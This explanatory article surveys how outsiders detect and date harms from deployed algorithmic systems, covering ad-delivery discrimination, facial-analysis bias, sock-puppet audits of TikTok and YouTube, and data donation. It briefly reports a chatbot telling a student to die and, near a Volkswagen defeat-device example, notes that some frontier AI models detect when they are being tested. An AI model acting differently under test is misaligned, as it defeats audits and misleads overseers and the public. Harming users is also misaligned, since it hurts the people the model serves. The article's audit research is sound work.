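# How outsiders detect harms in deployed algorithmic systems, and how long it takes

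## What counts as detection, and how to date it

Outside detection of algorithmic harm happens when people who neither build nor run a piece of software discover that it is hurting somebody. An example from before the web is SABRE, a computerised booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. The airline later put SABRE terminals in travel agencies, where they listed the flights of many airlines. Travel agents and rival carriers noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and in 1984 a federal rule required such systems to disclose how they sorted flights. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) present this case in *Auditing Algorithms* as a precedent for studying online platforms, where similar favouritism is much harder to see.

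An algorithm, as used here, is a finite sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out to produce a decision, such as which post to remove or which video to suggest next. One service usually runs several. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) gives the example of YouTube, which uses one algorithm to automate some of its moderation and another to recommend videos. An algorithmic system is the algorithm plus the data it runs on and the product around it, and it counts as deployed once its operator uses it on real people. The definition includes the data because bad behaviour may appear only when a particular program runs on a particular dataset. Sandvig and colleagues write that nobody should expect to find a line of code that instructs the computer to discriminate.

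An outsider is anyone who neither builds nor operates the system, such as a researcher, journalist, campaign group, user, lawyer or court. Regulators are a separate category because their job is to supervise operators. A researcher who obtains a platform's internal data is still an outsider, because the definition depends on a person's position rather than their access.

Nearly everything the public learns about these harms comes from outsiders and regulators. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, and found that internal monitoring had caught 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings brought the other 456, or 95%, to light. As Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz note, the database misses faults that companies find and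 fix quietly, so the 95% figure describes how harms become public and is weak evidence of how often companies catch their own mistakes.

### Why the person harmed may not know

Some harms are immediately obvious. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the student could read the message on the screen. In the same month changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could see the drop in their own figures, but a reader searching for news would have noticed nothing. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses these cases to show how much two incidents at one company can differ.

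Other harms are not visible to any one person. The campaign group Global Witness posted real job adverts on Facebook and let the platform's delivery-optimisation system choose who saw them. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. A woman who would have liked the mechanic's job had no way of discovering this skew, because users cannot know which adverts an advertiser aimed at them but the platform withheld (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023, *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*).

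A hypothetical example shows how little she could learn from her own experience. Suppose the advert reaches 10,000 people out of a million users, half of them women, and 96% of the people who see it are men, as before. Then 9,600 of the 500,000 men see it, or 1.9%, and 400 of the 500,000 women, or 0.08%. A man is 24 times as likely as a woman to get the advert, but 98% of men never see it either, so she can't infer the skew from not having seen it. The skew is visible only in the totals, which the platform holds and an outsider has to reconstruct.

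Conversely, a user may see an output but be unable to tell whether it indicates a problem. An odd recommendation can have many causes, and it is a problem only if it is part of a widespread pattern. Sandvig and colleagues give this as their main reason for preferring systematic tests to individual trial and error, though they acknowledge that trial and error catches some problems. For example, one researcher's manual searches were enough to show that Google placed its own health service first for health-related keywords.

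Operators have the data to compute totals, but they don't automatically see harms better than outsiders do, because someone has to think of computing the right total. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that providers and deployers may also miss incidents with diffuse effects.

### Existence, harm and knowledge

The word "detection" is often used for three different things: discovering that a system exists, showing that it causes harm, and showing that its operator knew. Travel agents knew SABRE existed because its terminals sat on their desks. The agents and rival airlines supplied the evidence of harm. Proof that the operator knew came from the company itself. Its employees called arranging the display in American's favour "screen science", and its president, Robert Crandall, was open about the practice in a way few later executives have been, telling Congress that preferential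 display was the competitive reason for building the system.

The order of difficulty can be quite different for a government agency's scoring software. The people it scores may believe that an official made the decision, so learning that the software exists is itself a discovery. It is only a first step, because even a full view of a system may not settle what its effects are. After Reddit published most of the code that ranks its posts, expert programmers kept arguing in public about what one part of it did.

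Only evidence of harm sets a detection date. A leaked memo can both supply that evidence and prove that the operator knew about the harm, which is part of what makes leaks valuable. An outside test shows what the system does but almost never shows who knew about it.

Harm can be shown with different degrees of certainty. Imana and colleagues trace how long it took to establish that advert delivery discriminates. Sweeney's 2013 study of Google Search adverts gave the first evidence of bias but could not identify its source. Competing advertisers might have been bidding more for some groups, or the groups might have used the service differently. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ruled out such explanations for Facebook. They bought adverts aimed at balanced audiences, accounted for market effects, and still found that delivery of job and housing adverts skewed by gender and race. The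 skew might still have been lawful if the platform was sending adverts to the people more likely to be qualified. Imana's team controlled for qualifications in 2021, using the gender make-up of several companies' existing staff, and concluded that the skew on Facebook may break US anti-discrimination law.

Outsiders detected the harm in 2019 if it is defined as a skew that Facebook's own algorithm produces, and in 2021 if it is defined as unlawful discrimination. The 2013 study examined another company's system, so it doesn't give a date for Facebook. Anyone comparing cases has to specify the harm and the operator before looking for the date, or the lag can shift by years.

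### Six dates and two lags

A complete case has six dates. The table shows an invented case in which a recruitment website deploys a system for distributing job adverts. The system works acceptably for eighteen months. Then an update trains it on users' clicks, and it begins to show adverts for supervisor jobs mainly to men.

| Date | What it marks | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The operator starts using the system on real people | 1 March 2019 |
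| Onset | The harm begins | 1 September 2020 |
| First knowledge inside | Someone at the operator learns of the harm | 15 January 2021 |
| Detection | An outsider first publishes evidence that the system is causing the harm | 1 March 2022 |
| Official acknowledgement | A regulator, a court or the operator formally accepts that the harm occurred | 10 November 2022 |
| Correction | The harm stops, or the operator changes the system | 1 June 2023 |

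The two lags are differences between these dates:

- detection lag = detection date − onset date
- correction lag = correction date − detection date

Here the detection lag is 18 months and the correction lag is 15, so the harm lasted 33 months. Counting from deployment would give a detection lag of 36 months, double the true figure, because it would include the 18 months before the harm began, when outsiders had nothing to detect. SABRE was also in service before its harm began, since American worked out how to bias the display only later.

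A harm counts as detected once it is published. If a user of the recruitment site had written to the company in the summer of 2021, the complaint might have informed the company, but it would not have changed the detection date. This rule is a little unfair to whoever noticed the harm first, but it is practical because private suspicions, unlike publications, mostly have no recorded date.

Neither lag measures the thirteen and a half months during which the company knew and the public did not. That interval is often the most damning part of a case and usually the last to come to light, because the memo that shows when it began tends to surface in a lawsuit or a leak long after everything else, and in many cases never surfaces. The order of the dates can also change. An operator may first learn of a harm from the newspaper, or may correct a system without ever acknowledging a problem.

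### Dating real cases

The date a harm began is the hardest date to establish from outside. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents from three public databases and tried to find this date for each. They could do so for 4,276, a little under half. Among incidents with both a start date and a date listed in the database, the listed date came a median of 117 days after the harm began. The gap was 5 days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter.

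That is probably the closest thing to a large-scale measure of detection lag, but it's rough. A listing date may differ from the date the first evidence was published. Where the records gave only a month or a year for the start, the coders used the first day of that period, which can lengthen a gap by up to a year. The incidents with a known start are also likely to be those with a definite moment, such as a crash or a fake video, because gradual harms, such as a slow skew in who sees which advert, tend to have no recorded beginning.

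Even harms that occur at a definite moment may be recorded late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean delay of 170 days across 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2014 and 2025. A few very late reports can raise a mean, so the typical delay may well be shorter. Still, nobody has to infer a collision from statistics, and California requires companies that test such vehicles on public roads to report every one. Some of the lag in these databases therefore clearly comes from paperwork and press attention, and would remain even if every harm were obvious.

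All such figures are biased toward short lags, because a lag can be measured only after someone has found the harm. A harm that began in 2023 and comes to light in 2031 is missing from every dataset compiled in 2026, and the harms missing for this reason are the ones that take longest to detect. Averages over known cases therefore understate the true lag, by an amount that nobody can calculate from those cases. When a type of harm has no recorded incidents at all, Abraham and colleagues borrow a phrase from public health and call this "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence".

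When the date a harm began is unknown, it is more honest to report the detection lag as a range than as a single number. The lag is at most the time from deployment to detection, since the harm cannot have begun before deployment, and at least the time from the earliest documented instance to detection.

Acknowledgement and correction may arrive piecemeal. In June 2022 Facebook settled with the US Department of Justice over its delivery of adverts, and in January 2023 it deployed changes for housing adverts, more than three years after the 2019 study. In Europe, Global Witness and a partner organisation complained about Facebook's job adverts to the Dutch human rights body, which found indirect gender discrimination in February 2025, in an opinion that the legal publication MediaLaws analyses. The French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, and Meta, Facebook's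 parent company, rejected it within a month, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). A single correction lag for Facebook's adverts would be meaningless, because their delivery has a correction date for housing in the United States and a disputed official finding for jobs in France.

### The routes to detection

Sandvig and colleagues sorted algorithm audits into five designs, and most later lists are based on theirs. In a code audit, the researcher reads the program. In a noninvasive user audit, people report what they saw on a service or share records of it. In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and copies the results. A sock-puppet audit uses programs that pose as users, and a crowdsourced audit replaces those programs with recruited human testers. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced design, largely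 because they feared that the other ways of collecting data at scale would break US computer-misuse law.

The Ada Lovelace Institute lists six methods. It keeps the five from Sandvig's group with small changes, reducing the noninvasive user audit to a user survey, and adds the API audit, in which researchers collect data through an interface the platform provides for outside programs. Sandvig's group used "crowdsourced audit" to mean testers following instructions, but the Institute also uses it for real users whose browser extension records what they see in ordinary use. This second arrangement is now commonly called data donation, and it is closer to the noninvasive user audit in the 2014 scheme.

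Both lists sort studies by how the data arrive. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by purpose, which is more useful for dating detection. It separates studies that uncover an unknown risk from studies that measure a suspected one. Studies that uncover a risk usually start from a chance observation and come from journalists, campaign groups or the people affected, while those that measure one usually come from academics. Detection dates mostly come from the first kind of study, and the careful measurement that settles an argument may follow years later.

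Neither list of methods includes whistleblowing, lawsuits or legal rights of access to data. Sandvig's group left them out deliberately in 2014, because it treated subpoenas and regulation as separate legal tools and wanted a form of scrutiny that would work where no law had been broken. The Institute, writing for regulators, said that technical audits need interviews and company documents alongside them. Legal access has since become a method in its own right, mainly through Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data that platforms do not publish. Documents and testimony also matter because outside testing cannot establish one of the six dates, the day on which someone inside first knew.

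## Test accounts and other controlled tests

Outsiders can test for a suspected harm without waiting for its victims to notice it. In a controlled test, they send a system inputs that differ in one respect, keep everything else the same and compare the outputs. Sock-puppet audits do this with simulated users, and chatbot testers similarly pose as users. Researchers and journalists have run similar tests with purchased adverts and photographs of faces.

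### How a sock-puppet audit works

Auditors begin by narrowing a suspected harm to something they can count. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, started from a concern that the site was steering children toward non-Indigenous content. The auditors turned this into questions a program could help answer, such as which content YouTube's search algorithm prioritises there.

Auditors then build matched accounts that differ in a single trait. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, an audit of advertising on TikTok, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired a simulated minor with a simulated adult of the same gender, location and interest, and ran both over the same days. Keeping the location constant takes work, because a platform can infer it from the internet connection. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes routing accounts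 through 100 residential connections in the United States, with matching language and time-zone settings.

Both accounts in a pair then follow the same script, which usually starts with a training phase that gives the platform data for personalisation. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts that watched election videos from left-leaning or right-leaning channels, matched by media type and follower count. The auditors checked that each account's recommendations leaned the intended way, retrained accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. Excluding those accounts is reasonable for studying how TikTok treats users whose politics it has inferred, but the results don't cover other users.

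Recording a feed can change it. TikTok plays videos as soon as they load, and a played video may count as a sign of interest, so the same auditors devised a way to collect recommendations without triggering a "watch". Auditors have to record what the platform does because its own explanations may be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

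Auditors also need to know how much feeds differ by chance, which they can measure by running identical accounts. Even accounts with the same history receive different feeds, so a gap between a 14-year-old's feed and a 30-year-old's proves little without this baseline. One way to create identical accounts is to copy an account after its first session, as *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) did, so that every copy starts with the same history.

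Suppose an auditor suspects that a video app shows more extreme-dieting videos to 14-year-olds than to adults. She creates 20 test pairs, each with one account listed as age 14 and one as age 30, and 20 twin pairs in which both accounts are listed as age 30. She runs the same script on all 80 accounts on the same days and records 500 videos shown to each. In these invented results, the younger account in a test pair receives 34 dieting videos on average and the older one 25, a gap of 9. The gaps between twins average close to zero but have a standard deviation of 14, so a gap of 15 or 20 in a single pair would not be unusual even with no difference in stated age.

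If age made no difference, the test pairs would simply be more twins. The calculation is then short:

- standard error of the average gap = 14 ÷ √20 = 3.1 videos
- observed gap in standard errors = 9 ÷ 3.1 = 2.9

Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one audit in 100, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the app treats the two ages differently.

She could get this badly wrong by counting videos instead of accounts, because the videos aren't independent. Watching one dieting video early on can lead to twenty more. The younger accounts received 680 dieting videos out of 10,000 and the older ones 500 out of 10,000. A standard test that treats each video as independent would put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below one in ten million. With only three pairs of accounts, the same average gap of 9 dieting videos per pair would be 1.1 standard errors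 from zero, even though the accounts would have recorded 3,000 videos.

She can also use the twins to work out how many accounts she needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% threshold, she needs roughly 8 × (s/d)² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the twins' gaps. Detecting a gap of 9 takes about 20 pairs, and detecting a gap half that size takes about 80. She should also choose the topic beforehand, because an auditor who tests 20 topics can expect one to pass the threshold by luck.

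### Facebook's housing adverts

Testing whether a platform permits something at all requires no statistics. On 28 October 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that it had bought an advert in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at house hunters and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it in 15 minutes. Since 1968, US law has banned housing adverts that indicate a racial preference. Facebook replied that an affinity, which it inferred from the pages and posts a user had liked, was not the same as race.

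Facebook had introduced these filters in November 2014, according to The Washington Times (2016), so the detection lag was at most two years. It may have been shorter, because ProPublica's advert proved that a landlord could exclude people by race but didn't show when a landlord first did so.

*Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016), a news article from two weeks later, reports that Facebook promised to end ethnic filters for housing, job and credit adverts. In February 2017 the company announced a system to enforce the ban. That November ProPublica repeated its test with the same targeting, and bought dozens more rental adverts that excluded groups such as Jews, mothers of high-school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every advert, all but one within three minutes, and later blamed a "technical failure". Without the retest, anyone compiling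 correction lags would have recorded a correction in February 2017, with a lag of about four months.

By the spring of 2018, Facebook had blocked advertisers from excluding people by race. But ProPublica and several fair-housing groups could still get much the same effect by excluding people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network.

Litigation brought the broader correction. In March 2019 Facebook settled five cases, two of them filed within weeks of the first article. It paid about $5 million, mostly toward legal costs, and agreed to stop letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit target people by age, gender or ZIP code, as ProPublica reported. The plaintiffs also won the right to test the platform themselves, according to the *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) by the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that represented some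 of them. The ACLU (2019) expected the changes to take effect in September 2019, almost three years after the detection date.

All this concerned advertisers' choices, not Facebook's own delivery algorithm, which decides who sees an advert within the audience the advertiser picked. When the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, the company said the department had no evidence against that algorithm. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) published such evidence within weeks, in *Discrimination through optimization*. They had spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, in groups that shared a target audience, budget and running time but differed in content. Rival advertisers' bids affected every advert in a group equally, so those bids could not explain why one advert reached mostly men and another mostly women.

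Facebook reports the gender of an advert's audience but not its race, so the team inferred race from region. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they built an audience of white voters from some regions of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook's regional breakdown of who saw an advert then also showed the breakdown by race. For the housing adverts, they also used a second audience with the regions swapped, so that a local preference for luxury rentals, for example, wouldn't be mistaken for a racial difference.

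To compare two audiences, they calculated

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men (or of white users) in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, and p is the share in both combined. They called a difference significant only if Z reached 2.576, which chance produces in about one comparison in 100. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white. Adverts for janitors reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Among the housing adverts, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to 72%.

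Facebook could still have attributed the difference to its users, since an advert that men click on more often will go to more men. To test this, Ali's team made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image data stayed in the file. When the adverts targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% male for the "masculine" squares and about 45% male for the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not tell the squares apart, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures and steering the adverts itself.

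The Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts in June 2022 and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to narrow the difference in makeup between the people eligible to see a housing advert and those who saw it. It launched a new system to do this in January 2023, 45 months after the study. That month the Justice Department published targets for the system. By the end of the year, the gap by sex had to be no more than 10 percentage points for 91.7% of the adverts covered. If half of the eligible audience is male, for instance, at least 40% of the people shown the advert must be male.

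*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Meta, 2023) reports that an independent reviewer found Meta's new system compliant. The reviewer used figures supplied by Meta and bought no adverts. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues bought adverts and ran the same one with and without the new system. The system narrowed the gaps as promised but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The official reviewer could not have detected this increase because Meta gave it no data on costs.

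### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Vendors of facial-analysis software corrected their products much faster than Facebook did. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The vendors sold these products to software developers, so the testers posed as a developer. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, had a dermatologist settle each person's skin type, and ran the portraits through all three products in April and May 2017.

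| Vendor | Error, all faces | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Microsoft could have advertised an accuracy of nearly 94% while its product misclassified one darker-skinned woman in five.

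The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which repeated the test in August 2018 to see how the vendors had responded. The original testers had sent the companies their results privately on 19 December 2017, and the New York Times published them on 9 February 2018, which is the detection date. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft 189 days after and Face++ 190. The correction lags, counted from publication, were about two weeks for IBM and four and a half months for the other two. IBM's update fixed the least, although it came first. Nobody had given the vendors the test portraits in the meantime, so they couldn't have closed the gap just by training on them.

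Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, far more than Microsoft or Face++ by then. This suggests that publicly naming a vendor prompts it to improve, although nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. It probably also helped that the correction made the product better for paying customers, whereas Facebook had to override predictions that its advertising business relied on.

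### Test accounts on TikTok and X

Social media feeds are harder to test than face classifiers because their output depends on everything the account has done before. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation that used more than 100 automated TikTok accounts. Each had assigned interests, which it revealed only by lingering on some videos and skipping others. When one account lingered on sad videos, TikTok detected the pattern within 40 minutes of viewing, and about 93% of the videos it showed the account after that were about sadness or depression.

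Amnesty International added a comparison group in November 2023. Its automated accounts posed as 13-year-olds, and some of them showed an interest in mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half the videos in those accounts' feeds were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as in the feeds of accounts without that interest. The comparison isolates the effect of the interest but not the effect of age, because Amnesty had no adult accounts with the same interest. Neither investigation shows how long detection took, because nobody outside TikTok knows when its feed began recommending videos this way.

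The 2026 audit by Solarova and colleagues included adult accounts for comparison. The DSA forbids platforms to show minors adverts based on profiling, but it defines an advert as something the platform itself is paid to promote, so it doesn't cover a video that a brand pays an influencer directly to make. The team ran three pairs of accounts for ten days and collected 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial. TikTok showed the minors' accounts few formal adverts, and these had no detectable connection to the minors' interests. Other commercial videos matched those interests closely, especially videos their creators had not labelled as commercial. The researchers estimated that this profiling was five to eight times as strong as in the formal adverts shown to adults.

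Three pairs of accounts is a small sample, even with thousands of videos, for the reason the dieting example showed. An effect this large is less likely to be due to chance than a small one, but the exact multiple deserves little weight until someone repeats the test with more accounts. The audit also detected a harm that the law permits. TikTok appears to comply with the ban, and an official auditor who checked only formal adverts would find nothing wrong.

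Election audits have used more accounts. For *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and examined the posts X recommended from people those accounts didn't follow. Right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure from these recommendations.

### Whether scripted accounts exaggerate

TikTok told the Journal that the newspaper's automated accounts did not behave like real people, whose interests are more varied. The objection applies to any scripted account. A program that lingers only on sad videos follows a narrower viewing pattern than almost any person, so it may receive a feed that almost no one sees.

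In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues based an experiment on this complaint. They argue that biased recommendations don't show that a recommender causes biased viewing, because showing that requires knowing what the same person would have watched without it.

They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a market-research company had recorded. From these they selected 125, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, who account for only about 1% of histories. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched. One account then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The other three let YouTube choose, by always playing the "up next" video,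 by picking at random from the sidebar, or by picking at random from the homepage. The difference between the person's path and a recommended path measures how much of the partisanship came from the person:

preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

On average, this number was positive for all three rules, meaning that the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the people they had started out imitating. It would have been negative if the recommender were radicalising people. The difference was small for centrists, but it grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video in the first 60, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. For someone who had watched 40 such videos, that adds up to more than one standard deviation.

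In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Earlier audits with scripted accounts had found that YouTube's recommendations were ideologically biased. Hosseinmardi's results are compatible with that finding, but they imply that the audits may have described the recommendations correctly and still been a poor guide to their effects. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that they compressed months of viewing into two or three days, scored whole channels instead of individual videos, and had no data from phones. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, and nobody can rerun the experiment on the old version.

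Auditors can address part of this problem. The counterfactual bots are themselves test accounts, so the study supports writing better scripts. Some auditors are already doing so. The 2026 study of personalisation drift on TikTok uses a language model to predict how the simulated user would react to each video, based on its description and transcript, though the model may not react as a person would. Matched pairs also help. If the minor's and the adult's accounts follow the same unrealistic script, the script can't be the reason their feeds differ, although it may affect how much they differ.

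Counterfactual comparisons also work poorly on some platforms. YouTube viewers can ignore the sidebar and find videos through searches and subscriptions, but on TikTok the recommender chooses the whole feed that users see when they open the app. That leaves hardly any path of the user's own to compare with the recommender's.

The most important reply is that an audit may be meant to protect a small group of users. Hosseinmardi's main results are averages for political viewing, and a feed can be harmless on average but dangerous for a few. Few 13-year-olds linger on every sad video, but a platform with a legal duty to protect minors owes that duty to them too. A scripted account can show what the platform would serve such a child, but counting these children requires records from real users. Headlines about test accounts tend to confuse what a child like this would be shown with how many such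 children there are. The dispute largely does not apply to tests of adverts, because Ali's team invented the adverts but Facebook delivered them to real people.

### What makes these tests fail

Platforms look for automated accounts to remove spam, and they may catch auditors' accounts too. A ban during a test shrinks the sample, and if it removes one account from a matched pair, the other has nothing to be compared with. If the platform bans the simulated teenagers at a higher rate than the other accounts, the remaining groups are no longer matched. Operators can also threaten auditors with legal action for breaking the terms of service.

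Personalisation makes test accounts laborious to prepare. A new account has no history, so its feed may differ from that of someone who joined five years ago, and an auditor can't build up five years of history in a week. Hosseinmardi's team created more than 150 Google accounts and reused them by clearing the watch history between experiments, after checking that the cleared history had no visible effect on recommendations. Because TikTok shows a constant stream of short videos, accounts there need far less training, which may be one reason so many recent audits study it.

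Platforms change their interfaces without notice, and a script that clicks on a particular button stops working when the button moves. Between ProPublica's two tests, Facebook renamed "Ethnic Affinity" as "Multicultural Affinity" and moved it from "Demographics" to "Behaviors". A reporter noticed and carried on, but a program searching for the old label would not have found it and might have recorded the filter as removed. Requests also sometimes fail, which is why an audit of TikTok's comment sections collected only about 60 recommended videos per account after training.

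Failures are especially hard to spot when a system behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found higher emissions when they measured exhaust on the road, and US regulators publicly accused the company in September 2015. Some frontier AI models now also detect when they are being tested.

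No one has shown that Facebook treated ProPublica's test adverts differently because it recognised the name, but its reviewers had good reason to know that name by 2018. That year Facebook approved many of the fair-housing groups' test adverts while refusing some of ProPublica's, and the groups' lawyer could only guess why. A well-known tester's result is therefore more convincing when a tester unknown to the operator gets the same result.

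## Data donated by users

Test accounts can't show how many real users a harm reaches. Platforms have records that could show this but seldom share them, so researchers ask users to donate their own data. *Risky business*, by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes data donation as an adversarial audit, which doesn't need the platform's cooperation. AlgorithmWatch has run several donation projects and found that they work only if the platform tolerates them.

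### Extensions, screen capture and exports

A browser extension is a small program that runs inside a web browser and can read the pages a user opens. It can copy each advert or recommendation and send it to researchers while a volunteer browses as usual. But most people use these platforms through phone apps, and AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) warns that recommendations may differ between phones and laptops.

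Browser extensions can't read phone apps, so researchers usually capture the screen instead. An app takes screenshots at intervals, or the volunteer records a session, and software extracts the text and pictures. This also collects whatever else was on the screen, including messages from people who never agreed to take part.

The third technique relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018, which entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Volunteers request this file and pass it on to researchers. Chatbot users can similarly donate their conversations. An export includes activity on phones and may go back to before the study began, so it can help to date the start of a harm. An extension records only what happens after it is installed. The weakness of exports is that the platform decides what the file contains.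 For example, a list of the videos someone watched doesn't show what else the platform offered them.

### One donation from consent to analysis

In *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021), The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, describes how it built Citizen Browser, a project to monitor Facebook. A survey company invited US adults to join a paid panel. Participants answered questions about their age, race, education, location and politics, installed a desktop program, and signed in to Facebook through a browser that the program controlled. One to three times a day, the program automatically opened the Facebook home page and the pages that suggest groups to join, saved the source code and a screenshot, and uploaded both.

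The panelists' Facebook feeds were largely about other people, who had not agreed to share their data, so software removed names, comments, friend requests and personal photos before any reporter looked at the data. The software also deleted the raw files after a month. The database kept links, news articles, recommended groups and pages, and each panelist's questionnaire answers, which let reporters compare what Facebook had recommended to Trump voters and Biden voters.

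AlgorithmWatch and its partners collected TikTok exports from users between 26 January and 31 March 2023. According to the University of Applied Sciences Potsdam's *Veröffentlichungen DataSkop*, their software requested each user's GDPR file, retrieved it when it was ready and displayed three charts of the user's behaviour. It asked users to donate their data only after showing them the charts, so they had some idea of what they were giving away.

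### How many donors a rare harm requires

Suppose a harm reaches a fraction p of a platform's users. A randomly chosen donor has escaped it with probability 1 − p, and n donors have all escaped it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the donations contain at least one case is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a harm that reaches 1 user in 10,000, p is 0.0001. Setting P to 95% gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

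or about 30,000 donors. For any rare harm the answer is close to 3 ÷ p. Such a harm is rare only as a proportion. Facebook had 2.7 billion monthly users when The Markup began, and 1 in 10,000 of them is 270,000 people.

Citizen Browser had about 1,900 panelists in January 2021, which would give it a 17% chance of including at least one case. If none of them showed the harm, it could still be reaching up to about 1 user in 630, at 95% confidence.

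Even 30,000 donors may be too few, because a single case looks like a fluke. A 95% chance of finding at least five cases requires about 92,000 donors. The formula also assumes that any case in the data gets noticed. If donors have to report cases themselves and only one in ten does, the number needed to find a single case rises from 30,000 to 300,000.

### Why volunteers bias the estimate

The formula treats donors as a random sample of users, which they almost never are. For example, on a platform where teenagers make up 10% of users, a harm that reaches 1 teenager in 1,000 and no adults affects 1 user in 10,000. If teenagers make up only 1% of donors, it affects 1 donor in 100,000. The researchers then need 300,000 donors for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and their estimate of the harm's frequency will be ten times too low on average. Recruiting more donors in the same way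 makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

Researchers who know the donors' ages can correct the estimate by giving each teenager 11 times the weight of an adult, which brings teenagers back up to 10% of the weighted sample. But weighting can't recover cases the sample missed, and it works only if teenagers who donate resemble those who don't.

Citizen Browser paid its panelists and sent invitations to a representative list of people, but its panel was still unrepresentative. About 95% of the people approached did not join, many because they didn't trust the software. Among panelists who had voted in 2020, 31% had chosen Trump, compared with 47% of all voters. Hispanic people made up 6% of the panel but 16% of the population, and the panel excluded anyone who used Facebook only on a phone. Reporters could account for politics by giving results separately for each group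 of voters, but they could not weight for distrust of research software because none of the most distrustful people had joined.

This problem is probably worse for projects that wait for volunteers. Clément Henin, a researcher who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, thinks browser plug-ins attract only people who are keen on auditing, and prefers data exports for that reason.

### RegretsReporter

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest of the early projects. It released its RegretsReporter browser extension to a test group on 22 July 2020 and to the public that September. Volunteers who regretted watching a YouTube video clicked an icon and filled in a form, and could attach a record of up to five pages they had visited beforehand. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones, so that Mozilla could calculate the rate of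 reports per video watched.

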